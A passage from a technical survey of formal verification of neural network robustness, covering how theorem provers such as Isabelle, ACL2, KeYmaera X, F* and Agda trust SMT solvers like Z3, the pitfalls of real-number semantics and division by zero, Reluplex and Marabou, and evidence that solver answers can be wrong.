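The first factor is not negative when x ≤ 1, and the second is a square plus a positive number, so their product is not negative. The kernel only has to multiply out the right-hand side and compare coefficients. John Harrison built this method into HOL Light. An outside program searches for the squares with numerical optimisation, and the method then rounds the floating-point results to exact fractions. If the rounding goes wrong, the identity fails and the kernel produces no theorem. A theorem of real algebra guarantees a certificate of this general form for every unsatisfiable system of polynomial inequalities, but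 the certificate can be too large to find.

Isabelle can also check evidence from a decomposition when there is only one variable. The tactic in *Deciding Univariate Polynomial Problems Using Untrusted Certificates in Isabelle/HOL* (2015) gets its certificates from Mathematica, a commercial algebra system, and stores them with the proof so that later runs don't need Mathematica. Mathematica replaced an earlier program that turned out to be slow, and no existing proofs had to change. For several variables, *Verified Quadratic Virtual Substitution for Real Arithmetic* (2021) goes beyond verifying a checker and proves a decision method itself correct in Isabelle, for variables that occur with degree at most two.

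### Exponentials and answers up to a tolerance

The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−x)), and tanh, a rescaled sigmoid, both use exponentials. Tarski asked whether his result extends to formulas with exponentials, and the question is still open. Angus Macintyre and Alex Wilkie showed in the 1990s that the result does extend if Schanuel's conjecture, an unproved statement in number theory, is true. Practical tools work around the problem in one of two ways.

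MetiTarski, a prover that Lawrence Paulson's group developed in Cambridge, replaces each special function with a polynomial or a fraction of polynomials that bounds it from above or below. Suppose we want to prove that sigmoid(x) ≤ 3/4 whenever x ≤ 1. This is equivalent to e^(−x) ≥ 1/3. For every real x we have:

e^(−x) ≥ 1 − x + x²/2 − x³/6

So we only need to show that the right-hand side is at least 1/3 when x ≤ 1. Multiplying by 6 and rearranging turns this into goal P, which we have already proved. A prover can accept the result without trusting MetiTarski if it has a proof of the bound and a certificate for the polynomial part. If the bound is too loose, MetiTarski fails to find a proof, even if the claim is true.

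The solver dReal changes the question. Sicun Gao, Jeremy Avigad and Edmund Clarke proposed in 2012 that a solver should be allowed a small error δ > 0, which the user chooses, on formulas whose variables have bounded ranges. The solver may then give one of two answers:

- unsat, which means that the formula has no solution
- δ-sat, which means that the formula has a solution after every inequality is loosened by δ

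A procedure that always gives one of these answers correctly is called δ-complete. Such procedures exist even for formulas with exponentials and sines, because they don't have to settle cases that depend on a difference smaller than δ.

Only an unsat answer can become a theorem, and unsat is exact. For the sigmoid claim, we would ask dReal to find an x between −10 and 1 with sigmoid(x) > 3/4. The largest value is sigmoid(1), about 0.731. With δ = 0.01, even the loosened inequality sigmoid(x) > 0.74 has no solution, so a correct solver must return unsat. With δ = 0.1, the loosened inequality is sigmoid(x) > 0.65, which x = 1 satisfies. The solver may then return δ-sat although the claim is true, and the user has to try again with a smaller δ. A smaller δ doesn't always help, though. The inequality e^x ≥ 1 + x is true everywhere but becomes an equality at 0, so δ-sat remains a permitted answer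 for every δ. A robustness claim with some distance to the boundary between labels doesn't have this problem.

### Whose real numbers?

A translation has to match the solver's type Real with a type in the prover. Isabelle, Rocq and the solvers describe the real numbers differently, but this does not affect which polynomial statements are true. Tarski's work shows that the same polynomial statements are true in any two number systems that satisfy the axioms of a real closed field.

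This result doesn't cover the prover ACL2, which has rational numbers but no irrational ones. Its variant ACL2(r) adds the real numbers. *Extending ACL2 with SMT Solvers* (Peng and Greenstreet, 2015) shows the difference with the claim that no x satisfies x·x = 2. ACL2 can prove this because √2 is irrational, while Z3 returns √2 as a counterexample. Z3 therefore can't be used to prove this theorem, but the mismatch doesn't create a false one, because a claim that holds for all real numbers also holds for all rational numbers. An existence claim would be dangerous, since Z3 could "prove" that 2 has a square root, which is false in ACL2. Peng and Greenstreet's translation therefore rejects formulas with quantifiers and treats every variable as universally quantified.

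For a ReLU network with rational weights, it does not matter whether the solver works over the reals or the rationals, because a linear query with rational coefficients that has a real solution also has a rational one.

Division causes more trouble, because every system needs some rule for 1/0:

| System | Value of 1/0 |
| --- | --- |
| Isabelle, Lean, ACL2 | 0 |
| Rocq, MathComp library | 0 |
| Rocq, original axioms of the standard library | Not specified |
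| SMT solvers such as Z3 | Any number the solver chooses |
| Floating-point hardware | Infinity |

SMT solvers allow division by zero to have any value, which is safe for provers that define it as 0. If Z3 finds no counterexample for any value of 1/0, there is none when 1/0 is 0. An external program that simplifies fractions without checking for zero denominators is not safe. Mathematica, for example, automatically replaces x/x with 1. If a translation sent it the claim "x/x = 1 for all x", Mathematica would confirm the claim and Isabelle would record a false theorem. The user could then set x = 0 and derive 0 = 1, because Isabelle defines 0/0 as 0.

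The problem can occur in work on neural networks. Singh, Sarita and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Verification of Soundness of DNN Certifiers*, use SMT solvers to check the rules by which bound propagation programs compute their limits. One of these rules, from a method named DeepPoly, covers a ReLU whose input z lies between l and u, where l is not positive and u is not negative. The upper limit for the output is:

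u/(u − l)·z − u·l/(u − l)

If l and u are both 0, the neuron's input is always 0 and the formula contains 0/0 twice. In Isabelle, the limit is then 0, which is correct. An SMT solver may set 0/0 to 1, which makes the limit −1, and report a counterexample. Evaluating the formula in floating point gives "not a number". Treating l = u as a separate case in the rule avoids the difference.

### Floating-point weights as exact fractions

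Trained networks usually store their weights as floating-point numbers, and one might expect a formula over the real numbers to describe them only approximately. In fact every finite floating-point number is an exact fraction, namely a whole number multiplied or divided by a power of 2. In single precision, which has 24 binary digits, the number closest to 0.1 is:

13421773/2²⁷ = 0.100000001490116...

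A floating-point weight that prints as 0.1 is stored as a binary fraction close to 1/10 but not equal to it. A translator can copy this fraction into a formula without loss, and an SMT solver that calculates with fractions will use exactly that value. If the translator writes 0.1 instead, the formula describes a slightly different network. With the fractions written out, linear arithmetic can express a ReLU network and its robustness query exactly, so the discussion above about deciding such queries applies.

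The running network still differs from this object because it rounds the result of each operation. Suppose the weight is multiplied by an input of 3. The exact product is 40265319/2²⁷, but its numerator needs 26 binary digits, so the hardware rounds the product to 40265320/2²⁷. The error is 1/2²⁷, less than a hundred-millionth. Larger networks perform millions of such operations, and attackers can exploit the accumulated error.

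### Smtlink: trusting Z3 from ACL2

Yan Peng and Mark Greenstreet built Smtlink at the University of British Columbia because they wanted to verify analogue and mixed-signal circuits, which combine continuous voltages with digital control. Proofs about such circuits need induction over time, which ACL2 does well, and large amounts of polynomial arithmetic, which it does badly. Peng and Greenstreet's slides *Combining SMT with Theorem Proving for AMS Verification* (2015) give the example of three inequalities:

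1.125x² + y² ≤ 1, x² − y² ≤ 1 and 3(x − 2.125)² − 3 ≤ y

These inequalities have no common solution. The first requires x to be below 0.943 and y to be at most 1, but for any such x the third requires y to be above 1.19. ACL2 failed to prove this automatically, even with its arithmetic libraries, while Z3 proved it in less than a millisecond.

ACL2 has no types, so its formulas can mean something different in Z3. For example, "x = y exactly when x − y = 0" is true for numbers but not for all ACL2 values, because in ACL2 the difference between a symbol and a list is 0. ACL2 also treats "true" as 0 in a sum, while Z3 treats it as 1. Smtlink therefore requires the user to state the type of every variable and rejects sums that contain truth values.

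The 2015 version handles a goal G in four steps:

1. It replaces the user's functions with their definitions until only nine basic operations remain. For a recursive function it stops at a fixed depth and puts a new variable in place of the deeper calls.
2. It replaces terms that Z3 can't handle with new variables. One example is zⁿ with an unknown exponent n. The user can add facts about these variables, such as zⁿ > 0.
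3. It translates the simplified goal G′ into Z3's language and asks Z3 whether the negation has a solution.
4. If Z3 returns unsat, Smtlink gives ACL2 two statements to prove, where A stands for all the assumptions added along the way: "if G′ and A, then G" and "A or G".

The two statements are enough to prove G. Z3 has established G′, so the first statement gives G when A holds, and the second gives G when A does not hold. ACL2 thus checks the complicated part of the translation, including whatever the user added, so a mistake in a hint can't produce a false theorem. ACL2 doesn't check step 3 or Z3's answer. According to the slides, the translation into Z3's language takes 656 lines of code, 39% of the total.

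One remaining weakness was that the unverified part of Smtlink also constructed the two statements. In *Smtlink 2.0*, Peng and Greenstreet (2018) divided the program into a chain of small steps. ACL2 has verified the programs for every step except the last, which rewrites the goal in Z3's syntax and runs Z3. For this step, they argue on paper that every counterexample in ACL2 corresponds to one in Z3, as the oracle rule requires of a translation. The argument works for ACL2(r) but is incomplete for ordinary ACL2, because they hadn't yet worked out how to extend its rational numbers to a real closed field. They also assume that Z3 is correct, and mention proof replay as a way to remove this assumption later.

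Their largest application was a digital phase-locked loop, a circuit that produces a signal at a fixed multiple of the frequency of a reference signal. Three numbers describe its state: a capacitance c, a voltage v and the time difference between the two signals. The output frequency depends on the first two:

f = f₀·(1 + αv)/(1 + βc)

Peng and Greenstreet proved that the circuit settles at the right frequency from every starting state. They turned a 13-page handwritten proof into 75 ACL2 lemmas and sent 10 of them to Z3, including the central polynomial inequality. They found one error in the handwritten proof while transcribing it. ACL2 completed the whole proof in a few minutes on a laptop.

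They defend their trust in Z3 by arguing that an error in Z3 or Smtlink is less likely than a circuit behaviour that the model leaves out, since the frequency formula above is a fit to simulation data. This argument is reasonable for a circuit but less convincing for a ReLU network, because the weights describe the network exactly apart from rounding. The solver then accounts for a larger share of the remaining risk, and it also handles much more of the proof than ten lemmas out of 75.

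### KeYmaera X: a small kernel and a large solver

KeYmaera X is a prover for systems in which a computer controls something that moves, such as a train or an aircraft. The user describes the system as a program with differential equations. The prover's rules then break a safety claim into smaller claims until only real arithmetic is left.

*The KeYmaera X Proof IDE* (2017) gives a small example in which a system, at each step, either subtracts 1 from x, which it may do only if x > 1, or lets x grow at a constant rate v ≥ 0 for some time. The claim is that x stays positive. For the subtraction, the proof rules leave the goal "if x > 1, then x − 1 > 0". For the growth, x becomes x + v·t after time t, so the goal is that x + v·t > 0 whenever x > 0, v ≥ 0 and t ≥ 0. This second goal is nonlinear because it multiplies the variables v and t. KeYmaera X sends such goals to an outside program for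 quantifier elimination.

KeYmaera X lets the user choose which solver handles real arithmetic. According to its *Documentation*, Z3 comes with the prover, but Mathematica and the related Wolfram Engine offer significantly more functionality. The prover accepts the solver's answer without a proof.

Mitsch and Platzer (2020), in *A Retrospective on Developing Hybrid System Provers in the KeYmaera Family*, report that KeYmaera X's kernel has only about 2,000 lines, compared with roughly 136,000 lines of critical code in the first KeYmaera. That is short enough for a reader to check. However, a theorem whose proof ends in a call to Mathematica also depends on Mathematica, whose source code is not public, and on the code that converts formulas between the two programs. According to the reference for KeYmaera X's code, Mathematica silently changes some expressions, such as the division 2/5 into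 the single number 2/5. That change is harmless, but simplifying x/x to 1 is wrong when x is zero. Mitsch and Platzer allow fractions in formulas only with sufficient care to avoid division by zero.

The form of a goal can affect solving time as much as its content does. An earlier prover in the family, KeYmaeraD, introduced a new variable for every assignment and kept the old ones. After the assignments x := x + 1, x := 2x and x := x − 2, it passed the solver five variables and the equations between them. Substituting the values instead gives the goal 2(x + 1) − 2 = 2y, under the assumption x = y. Mitsch and Platzer write that a single superfluous formula can make the difference between an answer within a second and no answer within a day, as the running time of cylindrical algebraic decomposition would suggest.

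*Implicit Definitions with Differential Equations for KeYmaera X (System Description)* (2022) adds support for exponentials and similar functions by letting users define a function with a differential equation. This required only small changes to the kernel. The sigmoid function, for instance, is the solution of s′ = s·(1 − s) with s(0) = 1/2. Because the right-hand side is a polynomial, the rules for differential equations can reduce some claims about the sigmoid to polynomial goals. The paper leaves connections to further arithmetic tools for future work.

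KeYmaera X has verified collision avoidance for aircraft, obstacle avoidance for ground robots and brakes for trains. Samuel Teuber and colleagues used it to prove that a system with a neural controller is safe whenever the controller satisfies a certain condition, and they used the neural network verifier NCubeV to show that the trained network satisfies it. As Daggitt and colleagues point out, Teuber's group combined the two results on paper, so no program checked that the prover and the verifier used the same condition.

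## First robustness proofs that trusted a solver, 2010 to 2021

Researchers used solvers to answer questions about neural networks several years before they used the answers in a prover. Around 2010, general SMT solvers could handle networks with about 20 hidden neurons, and in 2017 a specialised solver handled networks with 300. The first libraries that connected networks, solvers and provers appeared in 2019 and 2020, and their standard example was a network with a single neuron.

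### General solvers on small networks

*Automated Verification of Neural Networks* (Leofante, Narodytska and colleagues, 2018) traces the first attempts at rigorous verification to the early 2000s, when researchers hoped to use neural networks in aircraft. It dates the start of work with automated solvers to a 2010 paper by Luca Pulina and Armando Tacchella, who also co-wrote the survey.

Pulina and Tacchella asked whether the output of a network always stays within a given range. Their networks had sigmoid activations, which put the exact question out of a solver's reach. They therefore gave the solver a looser version of the network and refined it when necessary:

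1. Divide the possible inputs of each sigmoid into segments. On each segment, allow any output between the sigmoid's values at the two ends.
2. Ask the solver for an input that takes the looser network out of the range.
3. If the answer is unsat, the real network is safe, because the looser one allows everything the real one does.
4. If the solver finds a counterexample, run the real network on it. If the real output is also out of range, the network is unsafe.
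5. Otherwise, make the segments shorter and ask again.

One example is the claim that a single sigmoid's output is at most 0.65 for all inputs from 0 up to, but not including, 0.5. Segments of length 1 allow any output between 0.5 and 0.731, so the solver can return the input 0.4 with the output 0.7. This counterexample is spurious because the real output at 0.4 is 0.599. Segments of length 0.5 allow outputs only up to 0.622, so the solver returns unsat.

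The method worked only on small networks. In *Thoughts on “Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks”* (2016), a researcher called the network in the paper's case study "tiny" and wasn't sure the technique would scale. Pulina and Tacchella later compared the leading SMT solvers of the time on such problems. *Checking Safety of Neural Networks with SMT Solvers* (Tacchella, 2011) reports that the formulas were hard for all of them, which limited what anyone could verify in practice. The solvers handled no more than about 20 hidden neurons when given the whole network as one formula.

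None of this work addressed robustness. Interest in robustness grew after 2013, when researchers found that tiny changes to an image could make even the best networks misclassify it. Leofante and colleagues credit this discovery with reviving the field.

### Reluplex and Marabou

A ReLU network avoids the difficulty with sigmoids, but each ReLU adds an "or" to the formula. General solvers tend to pick one side of an "or" long before the arithmetic shows whether the choice matters. In 2017, Guy Katz, Clark Barrett and colleagues at Stanford published Reluplex, a solver that postpones the choice. They added a new kind of constraint, "r is the ReLU of z", to an existing program for the simplex method. The program can leave this constraint undecided while it works on everything else.

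The search proceeds as follows:

1. Give every neuron two variables, z for its input and r for its output. The weighted sums become linear equations. Nothing links z and r yet except the list of ReLU constraints.
2. Tighten the bounds on all variables. If the bounds fix the sign of some z, replace that neuron's ReLU constraint with a linear equation, either r = z or r = 0.
3. Run simplex on the linear part. If it has no solution, this case is unsat.
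4. If it has a solution, check whether r = ReLU(z) for every neuron. If so, the query is sat.
5. If some neuron violates its constraint, change its z or its r so that they match, and go back to step 3, because the change may have broken an equation or a bound.
6. If the same neuron has needed too many repairs, split the query into the cases z ≥ 0 and z ≤ 0 and search each one separately.

The query is unsat only if every case ends in step 3 without a solution.

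The small network above, with y = 2·ReLU(z2) − ReLU(z1), shows why step 6 is necessary. Suppose we ask whether y can reach 0.5 on the square [0,1]² and leave out the bound tightening for ReLU(z2), whose output we call r2. Simplex may start with x1 = x2 = 0 and r2 = 0.25, which gives y = 0.5. But z2 is 0, so r2 should be 0 too. The solver can fix this by raising x2, and with it z2, to 0.25. This also raises ReLU(z1) to 0.25, which lowers y to 0.25. Simplex then raises r2 to 0.375 to restore y = 0.5, and r2 again differs from ReLU(z2). If the solver continues this way, r2 takes the values 0.25, 0.375, 0.4375 and so on, approaching 0.5 but never reaching it. After a split, the case z2 ≥ 0 contains the equation r2 = z2, so simplex can find the solution x1 = 0, x2 = 0.5 directly.

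Bound tightening can make a split unnecessary. To prove that the label is stable on the square, the solver has to refute y ≥ 1.5. Since ReLU(z1) is never negative, 2·r2 must be at least 1.5, so r2 is at least 0.75. An inactive ReLU outputs 0, so this one must be active. That leaves y = x2 − 4·x1, which is at most 1, so the query is unsat. The solver needs one case instead of the two in the hand proof above because it uses the negated conclusion to tighten the bounds.

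Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It advises the aircraft to turn weakly or strongly to the left or right, or reports that it is clear of conflict. The designers had replaced the system's large lookup table with 45 neural networks, one for each combination of the previous advice and nine values of the time until the aircraft reach the same altitude. Each network has 300 ReLUs, so there are 2³⁰⁰ combinations of active and inactive neurons. Four of the results were:

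| Claim | Result | Time | Maximum split depth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| If an intruder is straight ahead and approaching, the advice is not "clear of conflict" | Proved | 7.8 hours | 22 |
| If an intruder is near and comes from the left, the advice is "strong right" | Proved | 5.4 hours | 46 |
| If an intruder is far away, the advice is "clear of conflict" | Proved | About 50 hours | 50 |
| If the vertical separation is large and the last advice was "weak left", the advice is "clear of conflict" or "weak left" | Counterexample found | | |

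The depths are averages over the networks concerned. A depth of 22 allows at most 2²² cases, or about four million, so the solver left most ReLUs unsplit. The counterexample in the last row confirmed an error the designers had already seen in simulations, and they planned to retrain the network.

Reluplex also proved or refuted local robustness for a few arbitrarily chosen inputs and distances. Each query took between a few seconds and a few hours, and when a counterexample existed, the solver found it within about 20 minutes. Checking global robustness was infeasible. Later verifiers are much faster.

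Katz and colleagues released Marabou in 2019. It kept this search but replaced the borrowed simplex program with its own. It also accepts other activation functions made of linear pieces, such as the maximum of several neurons, and can split a query into parts that run in parallel.

### One neuron in three languages

Users of Reluplex and Marabou must themselves connect the solvers' answers to whatever else is known about the system. In March 2019, Ekaterina Komendantskaya started a laboratory at Heriot-Watt University that looked for a language for defining a network, proving general facts about it and calling a solver. Komendantskaya's *Verification of Neural Networks for the masses* (2019) compares three candidate languages on a perceptron, a network with one neuron. The neuron should behave as an AND gate, which outputs 1 if both inputs are 1 and 0 if either is 0.

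Python with Z3 was the easiest combination to begin with, but Z3 had no access to the network defined in Python. Instead, Z3 generated a finite grid of inputs between 0.5 and 1.5, and Python ran the network on each of them. The user had to prove on paper that the grid was fine enough. Komendantskaya admits that this has a "testing flavour".

In Coq, the user can define the neuron exactly, with fractions as weights, and prove general lemmas about it. But when Komendantskaya tried to compute the output for the input (1, 1), Coq printed a long unevaluated expression instead of a number. One cause is that she ended the neuron's definition in her code with Qed, which hides the definition's contents from later computations. Ending it with Defined would have kept them visible. Her intended users were machine learning students, who would probably not have guessed this.

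F* is a programming language with the features of a proof assistant, and it sends most of its proof obligations to Z3. In F*, Komendantskaya could state a claim that covered infinitely many inputs, namely that the neuron outputs 1 whenever both inputs are at least 0.5. The weights were 0.194 and 0.195, and the threshold was 0.184. In the worst case, the weighted sum is 0.1945, just above the threshold, and Z3 accepted the claim.

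The claim holds, although the neuron is apparently not an AND gate. By the formula on the slides, it outputs 1 when the weighted sum exceeds the threshold of 0.184. For the input (1, 0), the sum is 0.194, which also exceeds the threshold, so these weights describe an OR gate. No Z3 query covered this input.

F* rejected a lemma stating that the output for (1, 1) is 1 because the types of the lemma and its proof did not match, even though the lemma is a special case of the claim that Z3 had just accepted. Komendantskaya concluded that F* was a good idea but needed better links to machine learning tools and to its own solver.

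### Robustness as a type

Her group turned the F* experiment into a library, StarChild, and wrote a similar one named Lazuli for Liquid Haskell, an extension of the language Haskell. Both rely on refinement types, which add a condition to an ordinary type. For example, the type "real number" can be refined to "real number between 0.9 and 1.1". Cordeiro and colleagues explain that a robustness claim refines the network's input and output types.

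Komendantskaya, Kienitz and Kokke (2020), in *Continuous Verification of Machine Learning*, give an example with a neuron that computes −0.9 + 0.5·x1 + 0.5·x2 and outputs 1 if the result is at least 0, and 0 otherwise. The user declares a function that takes two numbers within 0.1 of 1 and returns a number equal to 1, and defines it as the network. The type checker then has to confirm that the network fits this type:

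1. It assumes that x1 and x2 satisfy the input conditions.
2. It replaces the network with its definition and negates the output condition.
3. It sends the resulting formula to Z3.
4. If Z3 returns unsat, the type checker accepts the function.

The claim is true, but 0.1 is the largest tolerance for which it holds. At x1 = x2 = 0.9, the sum is exactly 0 and the neuron outputs 1.

From then on, the program can use the robustness claim like any other type. The type checker has not checked a proof, so the user must trust Z3 and the translation. HOL and Isabelle would tag such a theorem, but a tag would help little in F*, where almost every program depends on Z3's answers.

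For images, the group wanted to prove that if every pixel is within 0.01 of its value in a sample image, every output is within 0.1 of its value for the sample. This is the definition of robustness with a second constant δ. In their example, the highest output is 0.998 and at least one other is 0. If the outputs add up to 1, the others must all be close to 0, so a change of less than 0.1 in each output can't change the label.

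The smallest network that Komendantskaya and colleagues considered reasonable for MNIST has 784 inputs, 128 ReLUs and 10 outputs, with 101,770 parameters in total, compared with three for the AND gate. StarChild includes a script that converts networks from Keras, a Python library for machine learning, into F*, and the user has to trust this script too. One of the converted networks has 100 inputs, 64 ReLUs and 10 outputs according to its file name, which gives it 7,114 parameters. According to StarChild's documentation, F* "chokes up" on the larger of the two example networks.

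The same network is smaller because a statistical method first reduces each image to 100 numbers, which the network takes as input instead of pixels. This changes what a robustness theorem means. A theorem about these numbers applies to the image only if someone also works out how far a change in the pixels can move them.

Komendantskaya and colleagues similarly warn that each workaround they describe may result in verifying "a different object". The workarounds are verifying a smaller network when the original is too large, replacing difficult activation functions with piecewise linear ones, and retraining a network that isn't robust. The group recommends alternating between training and verification, which solves this problem only if the final network is the one that passed the last check.

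They needed straight lines because Z3 does not support exponentials. MetiTarski does, but they said it could handle at most four or five variables, and they needed hundreds.

### How Agda called a solver

Wen Kokke, a member of the group, also worked on libraries for Agda. In this prover, a theorem is a type, a proof is a program of that type, and the type checker checks the proof. *Schmitty* lets Agda call the SMT solvers Z3 and CVC4 on questions about integers and real numbers.

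Schmitty represents part of SMT-LIB, the standard input language of SMT solvers, inside Agda. A query is an Agda value, and its type records which variables the query declares and which answers it expects. For example, a query with the type

Script [] (INT ∷ INT ∷ []) (SAT ∷ [])

starts without variables, declares two integers and asks once whether the formula is satisfiable. Agda rejects a query that adds a truth value to a number or mentions a variable it hasn't declared. This largely removes the risk of malformed input that Böhme and Weber had pointed out for Yices.

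Type checking does not catch a well-formed query that has the wrong meaning. Schmitty's documentation shows how to prove that x = y follows from x ≤ y and y ≤ x. The script correctly asserts x ≤ y, y ≤ x and "x and y are different", which together have no solution. But the text describes the query as x ≤ y → y ≤ x → x ≢ y. This formula is satisfiable, for example by x = 1 and y = 0, since x ≤ y is then false and the implication is true. A user who entered that version would get no type error from Agda.

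Kokke extended Agda with a command, execTC, that runs another program during type checking. When Agda checks the line

z3 query ≡ unsat ∷ []

the following happens:

1. Schmitty prints the query as SMT-LIB text.
2. Agda looks up z3 in its list of permitted executables and runs the program stored at that location.
3. Z3 prints its answer, in this case the word "unsat".
4. Schmitty reads the text and turns it into the Agda value unsat.
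5. Agda puts this value in place of "z3 query". The statement is now unsat ∷ [] ≡ unsat ∷ [].

The user proves the statement with refl, the proof that a thing equals itself. Agda accepts refl if both sides compute to the same value, as they do here, so the proof is correct even if Z3 is wrong. But it establishes only that Z3 printed "unsat". The query no longer appears in the statement after step 5, so a user can't apply the proof to an input of the network and derive the label.

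To get a theorem that later proofs can use, the user states the claim as the type and writes solveZ3 as its proof. Schmitty derives the query from the claim. If Z3 finds a counterexample, the type checker reports it as an error. For the false claim that x − y ≤ x + y implies x = y, the error gives x = 1 and y = 0. If Z3 returns unsat, Agda accepts the claim as proved, although no one has constructed a proof. This is the oracle rule, and a wrong answer from Z3 can make Agda inconsistent.

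Agda allows system calls only if the file turns on the --allow-exec option and the user lists the solver's location in .agda/executables. Without these safeguards, type-checking a downloaded file could run any program on the computer. However, they don't check whether the solver's answers are correct. If the program at the listed location were a script that always printed "unsat", every query with a single check would succeed, including one for the false claim above.

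Agda's constructive logic poses a further difficulty. A proof of "A or B" in Agda is a program that returns either a proof of A or a proof of B, while an SMT solver may show that "A or B" must hold without determining which. Schmitty's planned work includes moving solver-backed theorems into a separate part of Agda where programs can't depend on which of the two holds.

### An AND gate in Amethyst

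*Amethyst* builds on Schmitty and adds neural networks. In StarChild, F* determines how to translate a program for Z3, whereas Amethyst constructs the query itself and can restrict it to the network's arithmetic. According to the documentation, its queries are far shorter than those of StarChild and Lazuli.

Its main example is again an AND gate with one neuron. The weights are 50 and 50, the bias is −75 and the activation is a sigmoid, so the output is:

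sigmoid(50·x1 + 50·x2 − 75)

The documentation states two properties. In the exact version, the inputs are 0 or 1, and the output must be exactly 1 if both inputs are 1 and exactly 0 otherwise. The tolerant version applies the same rule but counts any input or output within 0.2 of 1 as true and any within 0.2 of 0 as false. Z3 returned unsat for the negation of each property, and refl completed the proofs.

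The exact property is false for a real sigmoid, because 1/(1 + e^(−s)) is never 0 or 1. For the input (0, 1), the weighted sum is −25 and the output is about 1.4·10⁻¹¹, not 0, so a correct solver would have returned sat.

When the *Amethyst* code translates a network for the solver, it encodes a ReLU exactly, as "if x ≤ 0 then 0 else x", but replaces a sigmoid with sigmoidApprox, one of a family of piecewise-linear approximations. Z3 therefore found that the AND gate satisfies the exact property when this approximation replaces the sigmoid.

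Agda seems to use the same approximation, or a similar one, when it runs the network without a solver. The documentation gives a second proof of the exact property, in which Agda evaluates the network on the four inputs and refl confirms that the outputs are exactly 0, 0, 0 and 1. This proof would fail with an ordinary sigmoid, because Agda calculates in double precision, which can distinguish 1.4·10⁻¹¹ from 0. If it type-checks as printed, the formula matches the network as Agda runs it. Both differ from a network trained in Keras, which uses the ordinary sigmoid.

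The tolerant property does hold for the real sigmoid, as a short calculation shows:

- If both inputs are true, each is at least 0.8, so the weighted sum is at least 50·1.6 − 75 = 5.
- If one is true and the other false, they add up to at most 1.2 + 0.2 = 1.4, so the weighted sum is at most 50·1.4 − 75 = −5.
- If both are false, they add up to at most 0.4, so the weighted sum is at most −55.

The sigmoid increases with its input, from about 0.0067 at −5 to 0.9933 at 5, so the output is always well within 0.2 of the right value. A prover could check this without a solver. Since e^x ≥ 1 + x for every x, e⁵ is at least 6, so sigmoid(−5) = 1/(1 + e⁵) is at most 1/7, which is below 0.2. The case of two true inputs follows because sigmoid(5) = 1 − sigmoid(−5).

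Z3's answer would establish the tolerant property for the real sigmoid if it were combined with a proof of how far the approximation can be from the sigmoid. For example, the line 0.5 + s/4, which is tangent to the sigmoid at s = 0, differs from it by at most 0.12 once the line is cut off at 0 and 1. If Z3 proves that the approximate output is within 0.08 of the right value, the real output is within 0.2. In a network with several layers, later weights can magnify the error, so adding 0.12 is no longer enough.

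StarChild's AND gate shows what can happen without such a bound. It has the weights 228300/13 and the bias −337910/13, and its tolerance for the inputs is 0.24. The claim is that the output is exactly 0 or 1. If one input is false and the other true, they add up to at most 1.48, and the weighted sum is then:

(228300·1.48 − 337910)/13 = −2

The real sigmoid is 0.119 at −2, so the claim is too far off to be a rounding error. F* must have accepted it because its version of the sigmoid is 0 there. The line 0.5 + s/4 reaches 0 at s = −2, which suggests that StarChild uses this line or a similar one.

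Lazuli's example uses the same network with rounded weights and a smaller tolerance, as the copy of its documentation in Ecosyste.ms' *Lazuli* entry shows. The three examples compare as follows:

| Library | Input tolerance | Weighted sum when the output should be 0 | Weighted sum when it should be 1 | Claimed output | True for the real sigmoid? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| StarChild | 0.24 | At most −2 | At least 700 | Exactly 0 or 1 | No, the output can be 0.119 instead of 0 |
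| Lazuli | 0.1 | At most −4,919 | At least 5,617 | Exactly 0 or 1 | No, but the error is below 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰ |
| Amethyst | 0.2 | At most −5 | At least 5 | Within 0.2 of 0 or 1 | Yes |

Lazuli's claim is false for the mathematical function but true for a typical program. In double precision, the smallest positive number is about 5·10⁻³²⁴, so the hardware rounds the output to exactly 0 or 1.

A correct proof from Z3 would not have exposed the problem in StarChild, because the error is in the choice of function, not in Z3's reasoning. Schmitty could not yet replay proofs anyway. Its documentation lists reconstructing Z3 proofs as future work and refers to Böhme's method for Isabelle. It rates this task "hard" and most of the other items on the list "easy" or "moderate".

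These libraries stayed small. StarChild's repository has been read-only since September 2023. Amethyst's instructions include a step for adding Marabou to Agda's list of permitted executables, but the connection itself is listed there as pending. Agda gained a working connection to Marabou through Vehicle, a specification language that Kokke and Komendantskaya also worked on.

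## Evidence that solver answers can be wrong, 2020 to 2026

The F* and Agda libraries accept a robustness claim once a solver returns unsat. Since 2020, researchers have systematically tested such answers from general SMT solvers and neural network verifiers, and found wrong ones from both. These errors violate the second condition, that the solver's answer is right. Researchers have also built networks whose robustness proof is correct even though the running program gives a different label. These networks violate the third condition, that the network in the formula is the network that runs.

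### Bugs in general SMT solvers

A soundness bug makes a solver return sat for a formula without a solution, or unsat for a formula that has one. Only a wrong unsat can produce a false theorem under the oracle rule.

According to *On the Unusual Effectiveness of Type-Aware Operator Mutations for Testing SMT Solvers* (2020), before systematic testing began, users had reported fewer than 150 soundness bugs in Z3 between April 2015 and October 2019, and fewer than 50 in CVC4, the predecessor of cvc5, since July 2010. Nearly all of these bugs were found through applications that called the solver.

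Fuzzing runs a solver on many unusual formulas to find wrong answers, so the tester needs a way to recognise them. *Once4All* (2025) runs two solvers on each formula and counts a soundness bug when one returns sat and the other unsat. This comparison misses errors that both solvers share. A tester can also build a formula around a solution chosen in advance, so that any unsat answer must be wrong.

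In *Detecting Critical Bugs in SMT Solvers Using Blackbox Mutational Fuzzing*, Mansur, Wüstholz and colleagues (2020) tested seven mature solvers and found 29 previously unknown critical bugs, meaning bugs that lead to unsound results. Solver developers were already using the paper's fuzzer, STORM, to test new features before release. More solver bugs were found later, and *Once4All* could start from about 3,700 formulas that had triggered bugs in major solvers, including Z3 and cvc5.

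These numbers don't measure how likely a particular unsat answer is to be wrong. Fuzzers are designed to generate unusual formulas, and bugs in how a solver handles strings, bit-vectors or quantifiers can't affect a linear query about a ReLU network. But the results weaken the argument that years of heavy use make a solver safe to trust.

### Wrong answers in the yearly competition

Neural network verifiers have fewer users than Z3 and change faster. Since 2020 their developers have competed each year in VNN-COMP, where every tool receives the same networks and queries. The competition awards 10 points for a correct answer and deducts 150 for an incorrect one.

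VNN-COMP's organisers usually don't know the correct answers. In 2021, tools did not have to supply counterexamples, and several gave conflicting results. *The Second International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2021)* (2021) describes a rule under which a tool was judged wrong if it alone disagreed with the others, though the organisers admitted that such a tool might be right.

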